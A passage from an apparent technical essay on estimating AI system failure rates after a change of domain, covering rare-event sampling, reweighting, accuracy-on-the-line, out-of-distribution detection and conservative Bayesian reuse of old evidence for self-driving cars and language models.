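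Two methods from October 2026 try to reduce the amount of sampling needed even further. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) devotes more of its samples to continuing half-finished answers that seem likely to end in the rare behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies to models that developers have fine-tuned to make a fault rarer. It reverses the effect of that training and continues past the original model until the fault is common enough to measure, then extrapolates back to the rate in the finished model. Without such methods, 2,000 answers with no faults would only put an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate, by the rule of three.

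Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This matters most for agents with access to real systems. All of these methods also start from a particular prompt or a specified mix of inputs, so someone still has to find out what people in the new domain will ask.

### Simulating dangerous situations

Vehicle engineers use importance sampling too. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 100,000, and the automated vehicle crashes in 1 of every 50 such cases. The crash rate from cut-ins is then 2 in 10 million trips, and an ordinary simulation would need about 500 million trips to produce 100 crashes. An engineer can instead put a cut-in into half of the simulated trips, so that 10,000 trips include 5,000 cut-ins and produce about 100 crashes. Cut-ins are 50,000 times as common in this simulation as on the road, so each crash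 counts as 1/50,000 of a crash, and the estimated crash rate is again 2 in 10 million trips.

In practice the hard part is choosing which situations to oversample. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly and colleagues made testing on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times as fast as with ordinary simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues sped up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data of the simulated drivers, which then learned when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative. They also tried the method with a real automated vehicle on test tracks, using augmented reality to supply the other traffic.

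Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Oversampling, even by a factor of 100,000, can't help with a situation that the simulator never produces. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that a car repeatedly fixed until it passes a simulation is free only of the faults that simulation can find.

The objection is partly right. A simulator with realistic pedestrians, poles and signs can combine them in ways no engineer planned, and Koopman's own stop-sign example is one such combination. But it will not produce new types of object, and its combinations may occur at the wrong frequencies. If sharp cut-ins really occur on 1 trip in 20,000, the crash rate in the example is five times too low, however many trips the engineer simulates. Small errors in behaviour also matter. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical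 realism* describes a simulated roundabout that underestimates the crash rate because the distances between cars differ slightly from those on real roads.

Waymo, which simulates tens of billions of miles a week, similarly says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that simulation finds some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. But it says there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, partly because simulations can smooth over novel situations. Before a move to a new city, engineers can use simulation to test cheaply how the vehicle handles known hazards, but they need local data to learn how often those hazards occur.

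### When one trigger hits every copy

Some triggers affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stalls on one day in 1,000 on average. If the cars stall independently, about one stalls each day, and ten or more stall on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If a citywide power cut causes all the stalls, the average rate is the same, but the entire fleet stops on one day in 1,000.

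Correlated failures can overwhelm the remote assistants that robotaxi companies employ to help cars that are unsure what to do. A team large enough for an average day can't help 1,000 cars at once. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, including those caused by earthquakes and hurricanes. Koopman and colleagues point out that correlated failures also weaken the case for learning from near misses, because a company may not have time to fix the problem between the first incident and the next hundred.

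Rare events that affect every car at once also make a fleet's record look stronger than it is. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars runs for 500 days without a stall, which gives 500,000 car-days. If those car-days were independent, the upper bound would be 6 stalls per million car-days. But a citywide power cut could have happened on only 500 days, and a cut with a 1-in-1,000 chance each day has a 61% chance of not happening in that time. The correct bound for a shared trigger like this is 0.6% per day. More days without a stall would lower that bound, and so would including cars in other cities with separate power grids, but doubling the number of cars in the same city would not.

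Copies of a language model share the same weights and therefore the same faults, like Ariane 5's two guidance units. Because replies are sampled randomly, two users who send the same prompt may get different replies, but the probability of failure is the same for both. If a prompt that makes a model fail half the time spreads online and a million people try it, about 500,000 of them will see the failure. Testers whose test set contained this prompt once, or not at all, would have little warning of failures on that scale.

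## Can performance in a new domain be predicted from data in an old one?

Engineers can sometimes estimate a system's failure rate in a new domain before running it there. The simplest method is to weight each case in the old record by how much more or less often its kind of situation arises in the new domain. The survey *Domain Adaptations for Computer Vision Applications* dates work on this kind of change in the mix of situations, called covariate shift, to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

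### Reweighting the old record

For each of n old cases, let y be 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. The weight w is the frequency of that kind of situation in the new domain divided by its frequency in the old one. Then

estimated failure rate in the new domain = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) ÷ n

The formula works only if every situation in the new domain also occurs in the old one, and if the right response to each situation stays the same. For self-driving cars moved from a desert city, the first condition does not hold where it snows, and the second does not hold in New York City, which bans right turns on red.

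Large weights also make the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² ÷ (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Suppose a developer tests a language model on 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, but nine in ten of a new customer's questions are hard. Weighting the test results to match the customer's mix gives each hard question a weight of 9 and each easy one a weight of 1/9. The effective sample size is about 123, so the 1,000 test questions estimate the model's accuracy for this customer roughly as precisely as 123 of the customer's own questions would.

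In the earlier flood example, 100,000 trips in city A include about one that meets a flooded road. Floods are 100 times as common in city B, so this trip has a weight of 100, while every other trip has a weight of almost exactly 1. Floods cause ten of every eleven failures in city B, so nearly the whole estimate depends on this one trip. The estimated rate of flood failures is zero if the car got through and 1,000 per million trips if it failed, while the true rate is 10 per million. There is also a 37% chance that the record contains no flood.

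The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. It is about 91,000 here because only one weight is large. Engineers therefore also need to count their cases of each situation that could cause many failures. A usable estimate of the failure rate in floods might require ten flood failures, or about 1,000 flooded trips. Collecting those would take 100 million trips in city A but only a million in city B.

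For language models, even the weights are hard to obtain. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that prompts change over time and differ between places and groups of users, and that these differences are hard to define or measure across huge collections of text. Some differences may not appear in the data. If floods are deeper in city B and nobody recorded the depth, reweighting will underestimate the failure rate. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows how to bound worst-case performance, given an assumed strength for such unrecorded factors. Analysts can estimate that strength from data only if they have the right answers to some cases from the new domain.

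### A bound on the error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not require the frequency of each situation. It applies to classifiers that give one of two answers, such as "spam" or "not spam":

ε_new ≤ ε_old + ½d + λ

Here ε_new and ε_old are the classifier's error rates in the two domains. The term ½d measures how different the inputs are. Any two classifiers of the same type disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain, and ½d is the largest difference between those two shares that any pair can produce. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates in the two domains for the single classifier that does best on both together.

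The proof compares the system with this ideal classifier. In the new domain, the system can be wrong only where the ideal classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the new domain than in the old one. In the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound.

Analysts can estimate ½d without labels by training a separate classifier to guess which domain each input came from. If the best such classifier is right 55% of the time in each domain, ½d is 0.1. If it is right 90% of the time, ½d is 0.8. For a system with a 1% error rate in the old domain, the upper bound on its error rate in the new one would be at least 11% in the first case and 81% in the second. Pictures of a desert city and a snowy one are so easy to tell apart that ½d would be close to 1, and the bound would not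 rule out a 100% error rate, even if snow had no effect on the system's performance.

The full bound also includes a term for sampling error. With a million unlabelled examples from each domain, this term alone is about 0.68 at 95% confidence for a linear classifier with 999 inputs, and it would be much larger for a modern neural network. The bound is therefore almost never tight enough to certify a system, but it shows what the error in the new domain depends on.

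Nobody can know λ without labels from the new domain. Suppose two new cities look identical to a car's cameras, but only one allows right turns on red. A method that uses only unlabelled images must make the same prediction for both cities, so it will be wrong about at least one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) likewise acknowledges that no such method can always work without assumptions. Even a small labelled sample helps a lot. If 300 cases picked at random from the new domain contain no failures, the rule of three bounds its failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence, whatever happened in the old domain.

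### Deciding which measurements to repeat

An engineer who knows what causes failures may not have to measure everything again in a new domain. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) describes a method for deciding when an experimental result from one population carries over to another that researchers can only observe. Researchers draw a selection diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and extra marks show where the two populations differ. Algebraic rules then determine whether they can calculate the effect in the new population and, if so, what they need to measure in each population.

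*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three examples of how populations may differ. In each, researchers want to know the effect of a treatment.

| Difference between the populations | What to measure in the new population |
|---|---|
| The mix of ages | The mix of ages (the effect at each age carries over) |
| How a stand-in for age, such as language skill, depends on age, when the mix of ages is the same | Nothing (the overall effect carries over) |
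| How an intermediate step, such as a biomarker, responds to the treatment | That response (the rest of the causal chain carries over) |

In the second example, reweighting would do harm. The populations differ in language scores but not in age, so reweighting by language score would correct for an age difference that doesn't exist.

The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi company entering a new city. If only the amount of rain differs, weather records may be enough. If the road surface differs, the company needs to repeat its braking tests, but not its tests of how well the cameras see in rain. If local drivers behave differently in ways that directly cause crashes, it has to measure the crash rate again. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a test for whether any diagram permits transfer.

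The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the diagram. Leaving a factor unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both domains, and data from the old domain cannot confirm that assumption.

### Accuracy on the line

In theory, a classifier's accuracy can change in almost any way on new data, but experiments on image classifiers found a regular pattern. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the test for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with new photographs collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell. According to a line that Baek and colleagues later fitted to 50 classifiers, a classifier that scored 76% on the old test would score about 64% on the new one, and one that scored 85% would score about 75%. Classifiers that did better on the old test almost always did better on the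 new one too.

Researchers then tested larger changes. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten real-world datasets, includes satellite images from later years than the training data and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even training methods that had done well on artificial changes still showed large drops in accuracy on WILDS. DomainBed, an earlier comparison of 14 training methods, found that most of their reported gains came from inconsistent testing.

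In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's score in an old domain against its score in a new one. The plots used a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the points often lay very close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on the repeated ImageNet test and 98.4% on later satellite images. For new wildlife cameras it accounted for 88% among models that had first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among the others.

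Training on more data from the old domain moved a model along the line relating accuracy in the two domains, but did not change the line. Developers can therefore often expect a model that improves in the old domain to improve in the new one. However, the model's accuracy in the old domain does not carry over to the new one, and developers need labeled data from the new domain to estimate the line.

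For some changes in the data, models' accuracy before the change did not closely predict their accuracy after it. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs, a straight line relating accuracy on the original photographs to accuracy on the noisy ones accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. Among models with 95% accuracy on tumour images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

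They also offered a simple mathematical model of why lines appear. In this model, a straight line results when the data changes in a random direction unrelated to the classifiers' weaknesses. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the change, the pattern can break down completely. This is a reason for caution with systems that people try to trick, since attackers look for the inputs that cause failures.

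The lines are also of little use for predicting rare failures. If the ImageNet line held for a system that failed once in a million cases in the old domain, the system would fail about 14 times in a million in the new one. Reducing the line's slope from 0.946 to 0.9 would raise this to about 36. None of the 50 classifiers came close to that reliability, so we can't tell from their scores which figure is more accurate.

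### Predicting accuracy without labels

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without knowing the right answers, by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. When accuracy followed a line from the old domain to the new one, agreement followed almost the same line. Otherwise, agreement did not follow a line.

To use this method, a developer runs several networks on unlabelled inputs from the new domain, fits the line for agreement, and applies it to each network's accuracy in the old domain. For a network with 76% accuracy on the original ImageNet test, this line would predict about 66% on the repeated test, compared with about 64% from the line fitted with labels. The average error was at most two percentage points on datasets where the pattern held. If the line for agreement is weak, the prediction may be unreliable.

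Later tests were less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models, with 1 for a perfect ranking, and counted a score above 0.7 as a success. Nine of the ten methods succeeded on small photographs with artificial damage such as blur. None succeeded on either of the two wildlife-camera datasets. Agreement between networks was among the four best methods overall, but its score fell from 0.99 on the damaged photographs to 0.42 on one of the wildlife datasets.

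Yu and colleagues used three datasets to test models on the subgroup where the models did worst, and at most one method succeeded on each dataset. In one dataset, models had learned from photographs of faces that blond people were usually women, so they labelled blond men "not blond" with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will miss such errors. The methods worked well again on subgroups without such a misleading association.

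A line for average accuracy can hide the same problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched new domains for groups of examples on which models that did better in the old domain did worse. For one new wildlife camera, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.89 across all the photographs but −0.77 in a group of up to 1,000, about 16% of the total. This group included infrared photographs and partly hidden bobcats, while the rest were more like the training data, with bobcats centered and in daylight. In a test of detecting toxic online comments, such a group made up about half of the new data.

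Such a search will turn up some odd groups by chance, but two checks suggest that these were real. The correlation stayed negative for models not used in the search, and it was close to zero for the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain it. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. That is a strong reading of the result, because those percentages match the sizes of the largest groups with a correlation of −0.3, which is a modest tendency for better models to do worse rather than a complete reversal of the ranking.

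*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that many standard tests show a straight-line relationship between accuracy in the old domain and accuracy in the new one because they leave out the changes that would expose misleading associations. If so, the lines partly reflect which datasets researchers chose. A company can't safely assume that its next market will resemble those datasets.

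### What changes with large pretrained models

Large models train on so much text or so many images that it is hard to know which domains are new to them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that standard tests may be too easy for these models, possibly because their training data already covered the test domains. A small drop in accuracy on these tests may therefore mean only that the model had seen similar material before.

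Models still score lower on material chosen to be unfamiliar. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored about 87 on familiar images, and 75 and 59 on two unfamiliar sets. Models with similar accuracy can also lose different amounts. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how closely models' reasoning followed what was in the images. Among models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, those that followed the images more closely lost 4 to 7% less under new conditions. The overall correlation was 0.83, but it was based on only eight models and three tests.

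Predicting accuracy from how often networks agree requires networks that make different mistakes, but versions of one pretrained model tend to share their errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested ways to vary the versions. Starting each one with a different random final layer worked best. On damaged photographs, the predictions were then off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 37% when only the order of the training data changed. The language models tested, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, are now old.

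Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement beyond the expected level was 0.056 for a pair of models from 2024 and 0.178 for a pair from 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

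Shared errors do not always ruin the prediction, because the method depends on how much agreement changes between domains. But suppose two models are each 90% accurate in the old domain and 70% accurate in the new one, where they always make the same mistakes. They would agree 100% of the time in the new domain, so the drop in accuracy could not be detected from their agreement.

A second model can also serve as a judge. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds evidence from a large general model, because estimates that rely only on the model under test become less reliable as conditions change. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, used language models to predict the errors of text classifiers in 15 domains. Those predictions ranked the domains by accuracy better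 than measures of how much the text had changed. The method worked best when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the judge's predictions matched the classifier's real pattern of errors. Checking that match requires some labels.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also look for unfamiliar inputs while it is running and abstain when it finds one. A robotaxi might pull over or ask for remote help, and a diagnostic program might pass a scan to a doctor. The simplest detector flags any input where the system's confidence in its best answer is low. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this works well on small tests but poorly on ImageNet, perhaps because a classifier may give two similar categories close scores even when the photograph is ordinary. Most of the alternatives also give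 inconsistent results across datasets. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* proposes two other confidence scores and finds that they are better than existing ones for deciding when to abstain in changed conditions.

When new situations are rare, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. In the earlier example of a fleet making 100,000 trips a day, about 40 trips involve something new. A detector that catches 95% of new situations and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would raise about 38 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones each day. In a new city where half of all trips involved something new, most alarms would be correct, but the cars would abstain on half their trips.

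No detector can avoid both misses and false alarms when the two domains look alike. For any detector,

miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − D

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of inputs. If D is 0.1 and the detector flags 5% of inputs from the old domain, it must miss at least 85% of those from the new one. If the inputs look identical and only the right answer has changed, as with a ban on right turns, D is zero and the detector is no better than chance. Even this limit assumes that the designer knows what the new domain looks like. A detector built only from old inputs has no general guarantee, since new situations may resemble the inputs it accepts.

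Abstention lowers the failure rate only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If a system fails on 10% of new cases and its confidence is unrelated to its errors, abstaining on half of them leaves a 10% failure rate on the rest. Abstaining can raise the failure rate when the system is confident in its wrong answers, as with the blond men. To guarantee a particular failure rate on the cases the system accepts, the developer needs labels from the new domain or an assumption about how confidence relates to error there.

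Some researchers train detectors on a language model's internal activity to predict when it will make a mistake. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested such detectors on programs written by two models. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-Coder, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.78 when the programming language changed, and the detectors lost most of their advantage over the model's own confidence. For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, they lost all of that advantage. Much of the detectors' original skill came from recognising hard problems. A detector that used only Qwen3-Coder's activity after reading the problem and before writing any code also scored 0.89.

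*Legible Failures* (2026) had better results with errors in tracking which facts in a text belong together. A detector trained once still outperformed confidence in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information changed, and in five of the six when two of these changes were combined. But these were all variations on a single task, which is a smaller change than moving to another programming language.

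## How much credit should old evidence get in a new domain?

A company entering a new domain usually has a long record from the old one and only a short record from the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes two common practices, adding the records together as if nothing had changed or discarding the old one, and objects to both. Counting the old record in full can make a system look safer than it is, while discarding it wastes evidence that was expensive to collect.

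### Proven in use

Two industrial safety standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, accept past operation as evidence for parts that their makers did not develop to the standard. This is called a "proven in use" argument. The required amount of failure-free operation comes from the same calculation as the rule of three. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from Analog Devices, explains that IEC 61508 requires 95% confidence, so showing a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours. ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence, which takes 12 million hours for the same rate.

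Sources on the safety standard IEC 61508 differ on which past operating hours count as evidence for a new application. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, read the standard as accepting only hours from an identical system under identical conditions of use, which they consider too strict. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* also allows "sufficiently close" conditions if analysis and testing cover the differences. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", along with records of hours in use and firmware versions. For existing software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) covers proven-in-use claims only at the two lowest of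 the standard's four safety levels.

The record may also overstate reliability. Analog Devices points out that some units sit in storage as spares, and that users often tolerate software glitches without reporting them.

Other industries use a similar argument, that a new system or setting is no worse than the existing one. European railway engineers call this "globally at least equivalent", and US regulators of medical devices call it "substantial equivalence". UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, encourages developers to use operating experience in their safety case. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that these frameworks do not specify how much a belief in "no worse" should count once some new evidence is available.

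### Partial credit

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues used for a single domain, can also combine two records. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao had applied the idea to replacement software in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced*.

As in the single-domain case, the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, then reports the lowest confidence after the test under any prior consistent with those beliefs. A theorem identifies this worst prior, so the assessor doesn't have to search through them all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the worst prior depends on the question. Reusing the worst prior from another question may therefore give an answer that is too optimistic.

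Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They divide its driving into scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road. Let x be its unknown chance of failure per winter scenario and y its chance per summer scenario. The assessor states three beliefs:

- x is at most 1 in 10,000, with 80% probability.
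- y is at most 1 in 10,000, with 80% probability.
- y is no higher than x, with 90% probability.

The company wants to show that y is at most 1 in 1,000. If the vehicle completes a winter scenarios and b summer scenarios without failure, the probability of this clean record is

L = (1 − x)ᵃ(1 − y)ᵇ

For each prior, the confidence in the claim is the average of L with L set to zero wherever y is above 1 in 1,000, divided by the ordinary average of L. The method's result is the lowest confidence among the priors that fit the three beliefs.

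Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 from 200 clean summer scenarios with no winter record, and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one.

A single prior is enough to show that these confidence figures are too high to be the worst case. The prior in this table splits probability among four kinds of vehicle, where "bad" means a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000 and "good" means 1 in 10,000.

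| Kind of vehicle | Probability before testing | Chance of 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios | Probability after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both seasons | 70% | 88.7% | 84.7% |
| Bad in both seasons | 10% | 30.1% | 4.1% |
| Perfect in winter, bad in summer | 10% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
| Always fails in winter, good in summer | 10% | 0% | 0% |

This prior fits all three beliefs: the vehicle is good or perfect in winter with 80% probability, good in summer with 80% probability, and no worse in summer with 90% probability. After the clean record, the confidence that it meets the summer requirement is 84.7%, so the worst case cannot be 89.9%. Without the winter record, the same prior gives 82.7% instead of 84.4%. A formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 for the same beliefs also gives 84.7%. That formula still discounts the winter evidence heavily, making the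 1,000 winter scenarios equivalent to about 160 summer ones.

### Why more old evidence stops helping

Winter driving can show that a vehicle is not bad in both seasons, because a vehicle that was would probably have failed by now. But it cannot count against the possibility that a vehicle is perfect in winter and bad in summer, because that vehicle would also have a clean winter record. The assessor's 10% doubt about "no worse" therefore remains after any amount of winter driving. Even if the winter record ruled out every vehicle that is bad in both seasons, without counting against the good ones, the confidence would reach only about 89%.

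Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the gain as levelling off. According to the 2021 formula, the confidence eventually falls:

| Clean winter scenarios, with 200 clean summer ones | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.5% |

A vehicle that fails once in 10,000 winter scenarios has only about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 of them without a failure. Such a long clean run is better explained by a vehicle that never fails in winter, and under the worst-case prior that vehicle performs badly in summer. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "too good to be true". A very short winter record can also lower the worst-case confidence. In this example, a record of fewer than about 380 winter scenarios gives slightly less confidence than ignoring the winter evidence.

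Few engineers would believe that a vehicle's perfection in winter makes it unsafe in summer. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this possibility, but point out that the three stated beliefs do not rule it out. An assessor with evidence against it should state a further belief, which would remove the strange priors that allow it. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing a belief because it gives a better result.

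A stronger belief in "no worse" helps much more than extra winter driving. If the assessor were 99% sure instead of 90%, the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios would give a worst-case confidence of 91.5%, and 2,200 winter scenarios would raise it to 96.1%.

Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they considered a vehicle moving from one city to another. In the first city, the vehicle has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example. The assessor wants the same 95% confidence that it matches human drivers in the second city.

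| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Clean miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the second city requires more miles than the first did. The assessor began the first city with 90% confidence that the vehicle met its engineering goal, but the calculation for the second city replaces that belief with the weaker one that the vehicle performs no worse there than in the first. If the evidence for the engineering goal also applies in the second city, the assessor should include it too, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do for summer.

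### Where the confidence in "no worse" comes from

In the seasonal example, the assessor bases the 90% confidence on a comparison of road conditions. Adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. This is a reason to expect fewer failures in summer, but there is no formula for deriving the 90% from these two percentages.

According to Salako and colleagues, such a comparison is sound when the failure rate within each situation stays the same and the new domain has fewer of the situations where the system fails most. The overall failure rate then cannot rise.

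The first of these conditions is easy to get wrong. Suppose the vehicle fails in 500 per million adverse scenarios and 50 per million ordinary ones. Summer has fewer adverse scenarios, so the overall failure rate is about 91 per million in summer and 113 in winter. But if summer also brings more cyclists and glare, and these raise the failure rate in ordinary scenarios to 80 per million, the overall summer rate becomes about 118, slightly worse than winter's.

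Past experience is a better source for this confidence, and Salako and colleagues recommend using the history of similar systems. A company could count how often its earlier moves to new domains raised its failure rate. By the rule of three, about 30 comparable moves with no increase would support 90% confidence in the next one, and about 300 would support 99%. Few companies have made that many moves, and a company would also need enough data from each domain to know whether its failure rate had risen.

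The example also keeps the vehicle's software unchanged, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. If the software and the season change together, an assessor who is 90% sure that the update did no harm and 90% sure that the new season is no worse can claim only 80% confidence in both without further assumptions. In the seasonal example, that is too low for the winter record to help at all.

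### When the new domain may be harder

A move from winter to summer is a favourable case. A company moving from summer to winter, or from a desert city to a snowy one, may have little reason to believe that the new domain is no worse than the old one. Suppose the assessor in the seasonal example were only 70% sure that the new domain is no worse. The 2021 formula then gives a worst-case confidence of 76.5% with both records, compared with 82.7% from the 200 new scenarios alone. More driving in the old domain would lower the 76.5% figure further.

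The company can still claim partial credit for the old evidence if engineers can show that the failure rate in the new domain is at most three times the old rate. In that case, 3,000 scenarios without a failure in the old domain count for at least 1,000 in the new one. With 95% confidence, they bound the old rate at 1 in 1,000 and therefore the new rate at 3 in 1,000, the same bound that 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the new domain would give. But the factor of three is hard to justify when the new domain contains something the old one never did, such as snow. Engineers may do better to use the old record only for situations that occur in both domains and test the new situations separately.

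The company can also start with a few vehicles. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses conservative Bayesian inference to bound the chance of an accident over a limited period ahead, and the company can add vehicles as accident-free operation strengthens that prediction. Starting small limits the harm if the belief that the system is "no worse" in the new domain is wrong, but it does not make that belief more likely to be right.

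Strigini (2025) adds that a fallback claim can reduce the risk on early trips. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle's accident rate is at most 1 in 10 million trips, but has no idea what the rate is if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, the chance of an accident on the first trip is about 10%. If a separate argument, perhaps about the brakes, shows that the rate cannot exceed 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, this chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. The fallback stops helping much after about 10,000 accident-free trips, because by then the trips are strong evidence against higher rates.

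### When records omit the type of failure

Old evidence can also mislead when the company didn't record enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that monitors a self-driving car and decides when to intervene. The software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed.

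In their example, the assessor is initially 90% sure that the monitor fails in at most about 1 in 9 billion decisions. If the monitor makes no errors, distinguishing between types of error makes no difference. But one error after about 900 billion correct decisions lowers the assessor's confidence. An assessor who doesn't distinguish between types of error then needs around 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence in the original claim, while one who does needs around 10 trillion.

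The larger figure assumes that even a good monitor makes each type of error at some tiny minimum rate. Without that assumption, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor has not ruled out that good monitors never raise false alarms. If they never do, a single false alarm would prove that this monitor is not a good one.

An analysis that seems cautious can be far too optimistic when the data don't record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, the assessor would consider two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each.

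They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. When they allowed for some doubt about it, confidence rose at first as the clean record grew, then fell towards zero. A long run without failures might only mean that conditions had stayed easy, which is a particular concern when a company wants to rely on its record somewhere harder. Their results apply only between major changes of software or environment, so an assessor would have to combine them with a method that covers two domains before using them in a new city.

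### Comparing the evidence with the new domain

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hope to base the confidence in "no worse" on a measurement of how much two domains differ. The measure comes from an earlier paper by the same group at the University of Warwick. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compared a suite of test scenarios with the conditions a vehicle will meet in use. They sorted both by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, with two options for each, which gives 32 categories. The distance between them is

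D = ½(|s₁ − d₁| + |s₂ − d₂| + … + |s₃₂ − d₃₂|)

where s is a category's share of the test suite and d is its share of the domain. D is 0 if the shares all match and 1 if the two have no category in common. Since nobody knows the domain's true shares, the method starts from a range of prior beliefs, updates them with observations, and reports a range for D.

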